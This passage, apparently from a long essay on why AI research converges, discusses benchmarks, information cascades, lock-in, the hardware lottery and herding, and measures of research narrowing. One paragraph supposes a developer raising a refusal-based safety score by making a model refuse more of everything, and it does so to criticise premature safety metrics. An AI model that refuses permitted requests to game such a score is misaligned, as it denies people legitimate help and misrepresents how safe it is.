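Koch and Peterson used keywords to estimate how quickly researchers were publishing on each of five approaches. Papers on deep learning increased sharply from 2013, the year after AlexNet's win, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing fast, the other approaches' share of papers shrank. Their level output also suggests that the older methods lost newcomers more than they lost existing supporters.

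A single score can draw researchers to the leading method even if nobody believes that its rival is a worse idea. Suppose the leading method labels 90 percent of test images correctly and a rival labels 84 percent. One student improves the leader by one point, and another improves the rival by four. The second student has made the larger advance, but her method scores 88 percent, so only the first student can report a record. If reviewers expect records, the next student will start from the leader and use its published code and settings. The leader then gets more small improvements every year than the rival, so anyone who wants to revive the rival has a larger gap to close. Koch and Peterson call small improvements to a proven method the safest choice for a career.

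A similar calculation applies inside companies. A principal scientist at Apple said that the gains from adding data and computation might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

This mechanism explains only part of the shift, because benchmarks had existed for about 25 years before one method took over. The takeover also depended on deep learning's unusual ability to turn more data and computation into better scores. Koch and Peterson's later preprint, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on the interaction between benchmarking and deep learning, which it describes as a symbiosis. Benchmarking favoured deep learning because it scored models on accuracy, and deep learning made the field more dependent on benchmarking because such opaque models were hard to judge any other way.

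An argument in 2017 illustrates the second half of that claim. Ali Rahimi and Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers understood so little about why it worked. LeCun replied angrily that preferring methods with a good theory over methods that worked better was like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. He didn't claim that the theory existed. A reviewer who accepts his position and cannot examine a model's reasoning or its mathematical guarantees has little besides the score to review.

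The feedback between scores and methods is plausible and fits the dates. But counts of papers can't separate its effect from that of researchers choosing deep learning because it got better results.

Researchers converged on tests as well as methods. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, tracks the use of datasets from 2015 to 2020. It found that researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, and often borrowed datasets made for a different task. Most of the widely used benchmarks came from companies and elite universities. We should expect some concentration in a coordination game, but it gives the few people who design popular tests great influence over what everyone else tries to improve. If those tests favour large models, the companies that can afford the most computation also gain an advantage in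 the competition for scientific credit.

### The case for a shared score

The statistician David Donoho argues for this way of working, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". When researchers share data and code and compete on a common challenge, anyone can check a claim, compare it with others and build on it without negotiating with its author. Anyone who doubts a result can run the winning program themselves.

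A shared benchmark can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was a lot of stigma around deep learning and that people only began to change their minds after striking results on a benchmark they understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. In 2012, a benchmark helped to draw researchers away from the approaches they had shared, and it then helped them converge on deep learning.

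In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt defends benchmarks but accepts most of the criticism of them, including that they can perpetuate social biases, that companies have built datasets on the work of badly treated labourers, and that the system favours large technology companies. He asks why benchmarks have nevertheless driven so much progress. According to the textbooks, a test set is trustworthy only if researchers rarely look at it. In practice, thousands of people tested models on the same ImageNet images for years and kept whatever scored best, so they could have been adapting their models to the quirks of those images.

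Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by collecting new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. For Hardt, the important result is that the rankings replicated even though the scores did not. A researcher choosing which of two methods to build on needs to know which is better, but often doesn't need to know exactly how good either is.

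*Ideas Should Be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites studies with less reassuring results. They found that the top-ranked model often depends on which test set researchers happen to use, an effect known as the "benchmark lottery", and that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported gain. These findings are compatible with Hardt's point, because Recht's team compared two tests of the same skill, made in the same way, and included models that differed widely in accuracy. Rankings can be stable under those conditions and still change when the test measures another skill or when two models are nearly equal. So even if every benchmark were reliable, the field's direction would depend on which ones people had settled on.

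### Ideas that do not score well yet

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) accepts that benchmarks made AI productive but argues that they have a hidden drawback. It borrows the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one function and later served another. For instance, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also gain a second use, but only if someone preserves them until then. The mathematics of back-propagation appeared in Linnainmaa's master's thesis on rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks. Werbos was trying to forecast politics when he applied it to neural networks.

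Machine translation shows how benchmarks might make it harder for competing approaches to survive. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but non-neural statistical systems led the field until about 2014. Anyone proposing a neural system had to overcome a head start like the one the transformer has today, a burden that Lotfi and colleagues call an exaptation tax. They also quote Recht's remark, in a reply to Donoho, that machine learning concentrates on goals "where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't".

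An obvious problem with this evidence is that both examples, back-propagation and neural translation, survived. Neural translation also lacked adequate computers in 1997, and benchmarks eventually confirmed its value. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that disappeared. They draw a comparison to conservation, where we protect many species because we can't tell which will prove essential. That is a fair argument for keeping some variety, but it doesn't establish how much variety to fund or which neglected ideas to support. Their main proposal, a modest one, is that conferences could score papers under several rules in parallel, including one that rewards novelty, and accept the best under each.

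They also argue that whether a system is safe, aligned with human values or interpretable depends partly on standards that people still dispute, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird. Even for fairness, which seems easier to define, researchers have proved that several reasonable criteria cannot all hold at once under plausible conditions. If the field adopts an early measure of safety as its standard, researchers will compete to improve that number before anyone has shown that it tracks safety. Suppose the measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests. A developer could raise the score by making the model refuse more of everything, and the score would not measure dangerous behaviour that the test requests did not cover. The measure could still become a focal point because it came first and was easy to use.

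One objection is that safety research needs more measurement, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, succeeded because researchers could evaluate it. Lotfi and colleagues agree that safety needs metrics, but object to making them the main basis for choosing between ideas before anyone has validated them. This seems right, though they contrast capability and safety too sharply. Word accuracy, a capability metric, was also a debatable definition of understanding speech in 1987. And some safety questions, such as whether a model helped a tester break into a particular computer, are fairly plain matters of fact and therefore ready for a common score, though others are not.

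### Do companies still use the same tests?

Much of this history concerns academic papers, but developers now announce their most important results in press releases and blog posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 prominent developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements. The paper concludes that the results allow very limited comparison between models.

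That percentage overstates how fragmented the tests are, because it gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as a popular one. By their figures, about 17 benchmarks each appeared in the announcements of at least six developers. Single-developer benchmarks make up at most a third of all pairings of a developer with a benchmark it used. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8 percent of the announcements. GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, came next. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 major releases between April 2025 and March 2026, at least eight of which included scores on a version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. Developers still share a core of tests, to which they add others of their own choosing.

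Beyond the shared benchmarks, developers can choose tests that suit them. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that developers had fully or partly created and then used on their own models. Developers also disagree about what the shared benchmarks measure. Only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of programming. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning or, in one case, "cost-efficient intelligence".

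Companies have a reason to keep reporting the core tests whatever they think of the tests' quality, because omitting one that competitors report invites customers to suspect a poor result. This makes it unlikely that developers choose their tests independently. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless assumes that tests several developers chose independently are important evidence of capability, and so selects benchmarks for checking if at least two of five recent release reports cite them.

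The history of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, is consistent with this. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60 percent of the mentions of the test that Baack and colleagues found came after that report. Developers may have reasoned that a flawed test could still rank models correctly, as Hardt's argument would allow, or that no better test was available. But they may also have used it mainly because others did.

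Even popular tests now lose their value quickly. Once several models score close to the maximum, their ranking depends on a few questions, some of which may be marked against a wrong answer key. Lotfi and colleagues observe that the leading benchmarks had largely reached this point by mid-2026. Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 71.9 percent were no more than about three years old. DARPA's contest created a practice that lasted for decades, but the tests companies coordinate on need frequent replacement. The people who design the replacements therefore get repeated chances to influence what companies measure.

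So far safety has had little place in these public comparisons. Baack and colleagues found no benchmarks for bias, harm or security among the 231. They left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually report such tests, so the finding covers what companies advertise, not everything they measure. In the documents listed in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, OpenAI and Anthropic both used a test called BBQ when they reported on social bias, either alone or with one other test. Using the same test makes comparison easier, but it also leaves the public evidence on bias heavily dependent on that test.

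*Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) proposes a single, continuously updated benchmarking system, with quality control comparable to that of university entrance examinations. This would make it harder for a company to pick the tests that make it look best. It would also give the system's administrators much of the power that DARPA had in 1987, and the warning from Lotfi and colleagues would apply to any safety measure the administrators chose too early.

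## Why do researchers and companies adopt what others adopt?

A company might keep reporting scores on a flawed benchmark because its competitors do, and it could have several reasons for following them. It may take their choice as a sign that the test is better than it looks. It may want scores that customers can compare across companies, which requires a popular test. Its engineers may already have software that runs this test and not others. Or its managers may feel safer making the same mistake as everyone else. Any of these reasons can make a field converge, but each calls for a different remedy.

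### Learning from other people's choices

An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which people follow their predecessors and disregard their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can form among rational people who gain nothing from conforming.

Suppose researchers choose one after another between two methods, A and B. One is better, and before any testing, each is equally likely to be the better one. Each researcher runs a small private test that points to the better method 70 percent of the time. She can see what earlier researchers chose but not their test results, and if her evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

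The first researcher follows her test, so if she picks A, everyone can infer that her test favoured A. The second picks A if his test agrees. If his test favours B, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. If he picks A too, the third researcher knows that the first test favoured A and that the second probably did. Even if her own test favours B, A is still about 57 percent likely to be better, so she picks A whatever her test shows. Her choice therefore gives the fourth researcher no new information, and he and everyone after him are in the same position as she was. The thousandth researcher may see 999 people using A, but their choices reflect only the first two tests.

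If the first two choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh. After two choices, the group has settled on the better method with probability 59.5 percent, settled on the worse one with probability 19.5 percent, and is still undecided with probability 21 percent. It eventually settles on the better method with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], where *p* is the accuracy of a single test. At *p* = 0.7 this is 75.3 percent, so the group settles on the worse method about a quarter of the time. That is barely better than one researcher working alone, who is wrong 30 percent of the time. A majority vote of 101 private tests would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

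Bikhchandani and his co-authors think the history of tonsillectomy fits this pattern. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without support from controlled studies. In the late 1960s and 1970s, they operated six times as often in New England as in Sweden. Differences in how surgeons were paid could also have contributed to this gap, so the example is suggestive at best.

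A cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. Suppose a million researchers have chosen A, and someone publishes a single test, no better than anyone else's, that favours B. A researcher whose private test also favours B will now choose B. People start acting on their own tests again, so others can learn from their choices.

The model fits research badly here, because researchers publish results as well as choosing methods. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), points out that if everyone can see their predecessors' evidence, the group eventually settles on the right option. Even occasional publication helps a lot. In the 1992 paper's calculations for tests that are 75 percent accurate, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time if nobody publishes anything. If an average of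 one result becomes public along the way, the figure rises to 86 percent, and with ten it rises to 98 percent. A cascade is therefore an unlikely explanation for a method that has stayed dominant for years in a field where people share code and data.

The theory of informational cascades may be better at explaining beliefs that few people check. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that even physicists can't examine the evidence for every major theory, so they accept many because others have. Most of the AI researchers who dismissed multilayer networks in the 1970s had probably not worked through Minsky and Papert's proofs, and may have relied mainly on the fact that their colleagues had left the subject.

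Publication also can't supply results for methods that nobody has tried. In an example from the 2021 survey, option A either gains or loses 1, and option B either gains or loses 2. Suppose someone has tried A and everybody can see that it gains 1. A researcher whose private test favours B, with the usual 70 percent accuracy, expects B to gain 0.8 on average (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2), so she chooses A. Everyone else also chooses A, even if nearly all their private tests favour B. On these numbers, a couple of cheap pilot studies would be enough to get a neglected method like B tried, because publishing two tests that favour B would raise the chance that it works to 84 percent and its expected gain to about 1.4.

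AI companies publish less than academics do. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed one language-processing researcher who thought the field had become more open and reproducible "except for those tech companies who share nothing". Competitors can see what such a company releases but not which experiments it abandoned, so their situation is much closer to the original model.

Companies can also wait before they choose. In one model that the 2021 survey describes, every firm waits until the best-informed one acts, and then the rest follow immediately. Something similar happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had kept its own conversational model from the public, but it announced a chatbot in February 2023, and Anthropic and Baidu followed in March. However, ChatGPT's large audience was public evidence of demand, and a rival that did nothing risked losing customers, so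 the rush would have made sense even if no company had disregarded its private evidence.

### When a method improves with use

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. In a cascade, by contrast, popularity does not make the method better.

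Suppose half of all researchers value method A at 10 and method B at 8, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each method also gains 0.1 in value for every earlier adopter, because adopters write software, find errors and train students. Researchers arrive in random order and each chooses once.

A researcher inclined toward A chooses it as long as 10 + 0.1*a* is greater than 8 + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people already using each method, so she chooses B once it leads by more than 20 adopters. Everyone who arrives after that also chooses B, and its lead can only grow. This is lock-in, where earlier adoption means that any one adopter would lose too much by leaving an approach.

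Until one method leads by 21 adopters, the lead behaves like a running tally of coin tosses. Reaching that point takes 441 adopters on average, and either method is equally likely to win. Chance events matter most in this early period. A head start of ten adopters, perhaps because one popular professor teaches A, raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 74 percent, but ten extra people using A after B has locked in make no difference.

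A field can also lock in the worse method without any bad luck. Suppose all researchers initially value method A at 10 and method B at 8, but each adopter adds 0.05 to A's value or 0.1 to B's. The first researcher chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After 100 researchers have chosen A, it is worth 15. B would have been worth more than A with any number of users above 40, and 18 with 100. But nobody uses B, so it is still worth only 8 to the next researcher, and she chooses A too. To change this, a funder would have to pay about 70 researchers in a row to use B, starting with at least 7 for the first. Arthur similarly concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo lock-in.

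He also found that lock-in can get worse when people anticipate what later adopters will do. The doctoral student in the earlier example cares about the reviewers and employers she will meet in five years. If she and her classmates all try to guess which method will have won by then, a small lead now may be enough to convince them.

Lock-in depends on whether the benefits of popularity keep growing. Suppose in the first example a method stops improving after its fifteenth adopter. Popularity can then add at most 1.5 to its value, which is too little to overcome a preference of 2, so both methods stay in use. Many of the benefits in AI probably level off, because a software library with a hundred thousand users is not much better than one with fifty thousand.

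The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often lock in a much worse technology. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they argued that the evidence against the standard typewriter keyboard, a favourite example of lock-in, was poor. They also pointed out that anyone who owns a much better technology can profit by subsidizing its first users. This objection is reasonable for keyboards but applies less well to research methods, which usually have no owner who could recover the subsidy.

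Increasing returns are easiest to see in technical standards. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when connecting railways use the same one. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would support the protocol, and Google said so in April. Each company that joined gave toolmakers another reason to write for the protocol, which made it more useful to the others. Direct competitors agreed on a rival's standard in less than five months, although it helped that the standard was free and took little work to adopt.

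### The hardware and software lotteries

Neither model explains why a method is cheap to run. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Training a network consists largely of multiplying matrices, or big tables of numbers, which involves many simple operations that a machine could do at the same time. Ordinary processors instead work through instructions more or less in order and wait while data travels along a single channel from memory. Graphics chips happened to be much better suited to the task. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores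 and four graphics chips.

Earlier hardware and software favoured symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handled logical expressions well but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Most of the experimental machines of the 1980s also favoured logic programs. Hooker argues that we can't easily separate symbolic AI's long popularity from how well it fitted these tools.

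A hardware lottery can begin without researchers watching one another. Video-game players paid for the development of graphics chips, and isolated laboratories could each have discovered that the chips were good at training networks. Imitation begins when manufacturers design chips for methods that are already popular, and from then on the chips are a source of increasing returns. By Hooker's figures, a new chip took two or three years to develop, cost $30 million to $80 million, and was worth making only if it would be used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore preferred operations that were sure to remain in demand, such as matrix multiplication.

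Small differences in efficiency add up at the scale of modern training. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), Meta needed about 1.72 million hours of graphics-chip time to train the largest version of Llama 2, a language model released in 2023. A rival design that ran 10 percent slower on the same chips would have needed another 172,000 hours. Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, worries that chips made for transformers could sideline alternatives such as diffusion language models. He also thinks there is a benefit when hardware favors some approaches over others, because effort is concentrated on those that existing machines can run.

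Hooker argues that specialized chips put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. Her best evidence is capsule networks, a computer vision design that tries to track how the parts of an object fit together. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that make standard networks fast. They might have failed on any hardware, though, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared with different machines.

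Researchers can also change a design to fit the chips. In 2024 Gu and Dao redesigned Mamba, the state-space model described earlier, to make more use of matrix multiplication, and it became much faster to train. A company could fairly count that speed as merit. But if designs have to be adapted in this way to be adopted, today's alternatives are mostly ones that suit hardware built for the transformer.

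Gururaja and colleagues found a similar "software lottery" in language processing. Researchers used to write much of their own code, and one recalled spending about 90 percent of the time reimplementing other people's papers. Shared libraries removed most of that work. One interviewee said of the most popular library for building neural networks, "everybody uses PyTorch, so now I use PyTorch too". The interviewees described such software as a kind of hidden funding, since it lets a group attempt projects it would otherwise lack the resources for, as long as they fit the library.

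The clearest case is the programming language Python. Several mid-career researchers strongly disliked it, and one called its handling of data in memory "a complete disaster". Yet even the strongest critics used it for most of their work, because they lacked good tools for other languages or colleagues who knew them. These researchers had formed their own opinion of Python and set it aside for practical reasons, so they weren't in an information cascade.

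Neural networks have a head start over other methods, much as the transformer does over its rivals. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) point out in *Making Intelligence* that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty as probabilities, would perform with as much investment as neural networks have received.

### Reputation, credit and careers

People may also follow others to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations can find it rational to copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, able managers tend to receive similar information, so when two managers make the same choice, employers take it as a sign that both are able. If the investment then fails, employers may put it down to bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. A manager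 who chose differently and failed doesn't get that excuse. In a published comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in this model may herd even if able ones do not receive similar information.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a head of research thinks an uncommon approach has a 60 percent chance of success and the common one has 50 percent. She keeps her job if the project succeeds. If it fails, she has an 80 percent chance of keeping her job when every competitor has failed in the same way, but only a 30 percent chance when she has failed alone. The common approach therefore gives her a 90 percent chance of keeping her job, and the uncommon one gives her 72 percent. She would have to give the uncommon approach about an 86 percent chance of success for it to be safer for her, although her company would prefer it at anything above 50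 percent.

Direct evidence of this among AI companies is hard to find. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that he saw a greater risk in moving too slowly. He was talking about losses to the company, and he can hardly lose his job because he controls a majority of its votes, so the remark isn't clear evidence of herding, though it sounds a little like it. The theory applies better to hired executives and fund managers who have to explain a failure to someone else.

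In science, reputation also affects whose work people notice. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar contributions. He thought this was unfair to individuals but sometimes useful to science, because researchers can't read everything and a well-known name helps a good idea spread.

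Later studies support parts of this. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early grant with those who had narrowly missed one. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding, partly because the others applied less often. Andrew Tomkins and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining in which only some reviewers could see the authors' names. Those reviewers were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at leading universities and companies. Neither study examined which methods researchers used, but a method probably spreads faster if a famous laboratory proposes it.

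Following the most expert person can leave the group worse off. Suppose the first researcher in the cascade example has a test that is 71 percent accurate and everyone else's is 70 percent accurate. Everyone else will always defer to her, so the group uses only her evidence and is right 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when all the tests were equally accurate. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, addressed this problem by having its junior judges vote first.

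Peer review adds to the pressure. Several of the language-processing researchers worried about how the field's rapid growth had affected reviewing, and a senior industry researcher said most reviewers were now junior. Some also thought the pressure on young researchers to publish reinforced existing norms, because work far from current methods takes longer to get started. In economics, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected Arthur's first paper on increasing returns over six years because the subject seemed esoteric. It now has more than 12,000 citations. But we hear about this paper because it eventually succeeded, so it doesn't show how often reviewers reject unusual papers for good reasons.

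Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that universities interview new academics partly because other universities have shown interest in them. A department might follow the others because it trusts their judgement, or because hiring somebody nobody else wanted could hurt its reputation.

The same ambiguity arises with investors who fund imitators of a successful company. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, model investors who don't know how good a new technology is and learn from how much others invest. In their model, an unproductive technology can cause a boom and then a bust even though no one worries about reputation. Investors in AI also seem to follow people as much as methods. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. LeCun raised about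 $1 billion in 2026 for an approach that most of the industry had passed over. Disagreeing with the field is less risky for a famous scientist than for a doctoral student.

Researchers also have career reasons to depart from popular methods. Many researchers interviewed gave low status to papers that apply a popular method to another task, and they worried that someone else would publish the same idea first. Once a method has succeeded on enough tasks, another success is no longer surprising and becomes harder to publish. This gives ambitious researchers a reason to try something new, but what they try may be a variation on the same method.

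### Telling the reasons apart

*Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) distinguishes the effects of payoffs, reputation and information on investors' behaviour. Similar effects, along with those of hardware and software, are worth looking for in AI.

| Why people follow | What would make them stop | Effect of more adopters |
|---|---|---|
| They learn from others' choices | A new public result | None once the cascade has begun |
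| The method improves with use | Colleagues switching at the same time | Leaving becomes more costly |
| The method suits available chips and software | Good, cheap tools for another method | More tools for the same method |
| They fear failing alone | Protection from blame | Failing alone looks worse |

The effect of more adopters is one of the most useful clues to why people conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a cascade stays fragile however many people join it, whereas conformity due to payoffs or sanctions becomes more robust as more people conform. If a modest new result quickly changes what a field does, people had probably been relying on one another's choices. If everyone has known about a method's faults for years and still uses it, as with Python, new information is unlikely to make them switch.

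Anonymous surveys can help detect reputational pressure. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers about controversial claims in their field and asked them to guess how others would answer. The respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve the field's important problems. Some of them may therefore have been adapting to a consensus that didn't exist. The survey came before ChatGPT, and opinions about scaling have probably changed since.

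Similar products from different companies are much weaker evidence. In December 2024 Google released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. In February 2025 OpenAI and Perplexity released tools with the same name, and xAI released one called DeepSearch. The names were surely copied, but two months is a short time to build such a product from scratch. The companies may have been working on the idea separately, once their models could reason well enough to make it possible. To tell, we would need to know when each project began and what each company had learned from its own tests about what to build, and companies seldom disclose either.

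An experiment could separate the four reasons more directly. A funder could choose a promising but unpopular method and randomly divide doctoral students who might use it into four groups. It would give the first group good new evidence that the method works, and arrange for the second group's classmates and supervisors to adopt it with them. It would give the third group well-maintained software and suitable chips, and the fourth a guaranteed salary for several years, whatever they published. If one group had the most students switch to the method, the obstacle removed for that group would be the one that had mattered most, at least for students and that method.

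## Has AI research become too narrow?

Imitation, shared tools and the fear of failing alone could all draw researchers toward the same few approaches. Several groups have looked for this narrowing by measuring how varied AI papers are and who builds the leading models. These measurements alone can't show that the field is too narrow, because that also depends on what the field would gain from exploring more approaches.

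### Measuring variety in papers

For *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) downloaded all 1.84 million articles posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. They picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to occur together into more than 550 topics, such as medical scans or online advertising, and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic.

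They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. Weitzman's measure is how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two, giving the average distance between the topics of two randomly chosen papers.

Suppose half of a field's papers are about recognizing images and half are about proving theorems, and these topics are 0.8 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random papers have different topics half the time, so the Rao-Stirling score is half of 0.8, or 0.4. If image recognition grows to 90 percent of papers, the score falls to 0.14, but Weitzman's measure stays the same because both topics still exist. If the field instead stays evenly divided, but between two kinds of image recognition that are only 0.2 apart, the score falls to 0.1.

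Diversity rose strongly after 2012 by the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, then levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly levelled off earlier. The team repeated the analysis with a different topic algorithm and a different way of identifying AI papers, and again found a rise followed by a plateau and, in some versions, a decline. They call this broadly consistent with a narrowing of AI research. But a plateau means only that the field stopped becoming more varied, and it may still have been more varied in 2020 than in 2012.

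Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found an earlier turning point. They sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals, published between 1990 and 2021, into 150 topics. The topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and more unequal afterwards. They think the rise of deep learning may explain the change. The two studies disagree about the years from 2012 to 2017. One possible reason is that few AI researchers used arXiv before 2012, so some of the increase in variety that Klinger and colleagues found may have come from established groups starting to post their papers there.

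The most recent measurement covers all of computer science. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the vocabulary of two random papers differs. From 2015 to 2025, papers in computer science became steadily more alike, while those in physics and mathematics did not. The trend began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Based on the most common terms, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues concluded that the discipline was converging on deep learning and generative AI.

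This doesn't necessarily mean that AI research itself has narrowed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI accounted for 40.9 percent of computer science publications in 2024. As that share grows, two random computer science papers are more likely to both be about AI, so papers become more alike on average even if AI research is as varied as ever. Writing conventions can also make papers more alike. In biology and medicine, Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of an apparent loss of variety came from standard statements about licences and authors' roles. In computer science, the share of papers that follow one seven-section template rose from 1 to 19 percent.

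Shares can also mislead when a field is growing. If a topic falls from 10 percent of 10,000 papers to 4 percent of 50,000, twice as many people may be working on it. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found a similar pattern at a language-processing conference. Papers on large language models went from very few before 2022 to about 445 in 2025, while older topics, such as identifying names of people and places in a text, stayed small but stable. Some topics do have fewer papers than before. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares 2019–2021 with 2022–2024 and lists classical statistical inference and the theory of fairness among the topics that declined most. The list also includes the training of deep networks, so the decline was not limited to rivals of deep learning. New topics also keep appearing. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale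 Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers 22 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found growth in work on safety, on AI agents and on reasoning that combines text with images.

All these studies do not clearly separate variety in subjects from variety in methods. A paper on medical scans and a paper on legal contracts count as different topics even if both adapt the same transformer. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that formerly separate areas are merging. Active language-processing researchers published about 4 percent of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31 percent in 2025. A shared method would make such a move easier, though the prestige of those conferences may also have attracted the researchers.

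### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one company-affiliated author with other papers. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computer hardware, while universities did relatively more work on health, law and ethics. The gap was less clear when the team compared individual organizations and adjusted for how much each published, as only 5 of the 18 estimates clearly differed from zero. The narrowest organizations included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. Elite universities may therefore resemble large companies more than they resemble other universities.

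Company papers also received about twice as many citations, and they were still cited more after the team adjusted for topic and year. This could mean companies influence what others study, but the team says its analysis can't establish that.

Companies have a much larger advantage in building models than in writing papers. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* summarizes figures from Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson on how that advantage grew. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to nearly 70 percent in 2020. Industry built 11 percent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with a university, had the leading model 26 percent of the time in 2013 and 90 percent in 2022.

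The latest figures are similar. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies alone built 87 of these, and universities alone built one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95. The research group Epoch AI chose the models by hand, so the list is incomplete, but a different selection is very unlikely to reverse such a large gap.

Universities, however, produced 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024, and the number of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Industry may be losing influence over research, or companies may be publishing less of their best work. The second explanation fits their growing secrecy, since developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models.

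### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), since revised and accepted by *Nature*, is a much larger study of a related question. It analyses 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and excludes computer science, so its results concern biologists, physicists and others who use AI, not the people who develop it.

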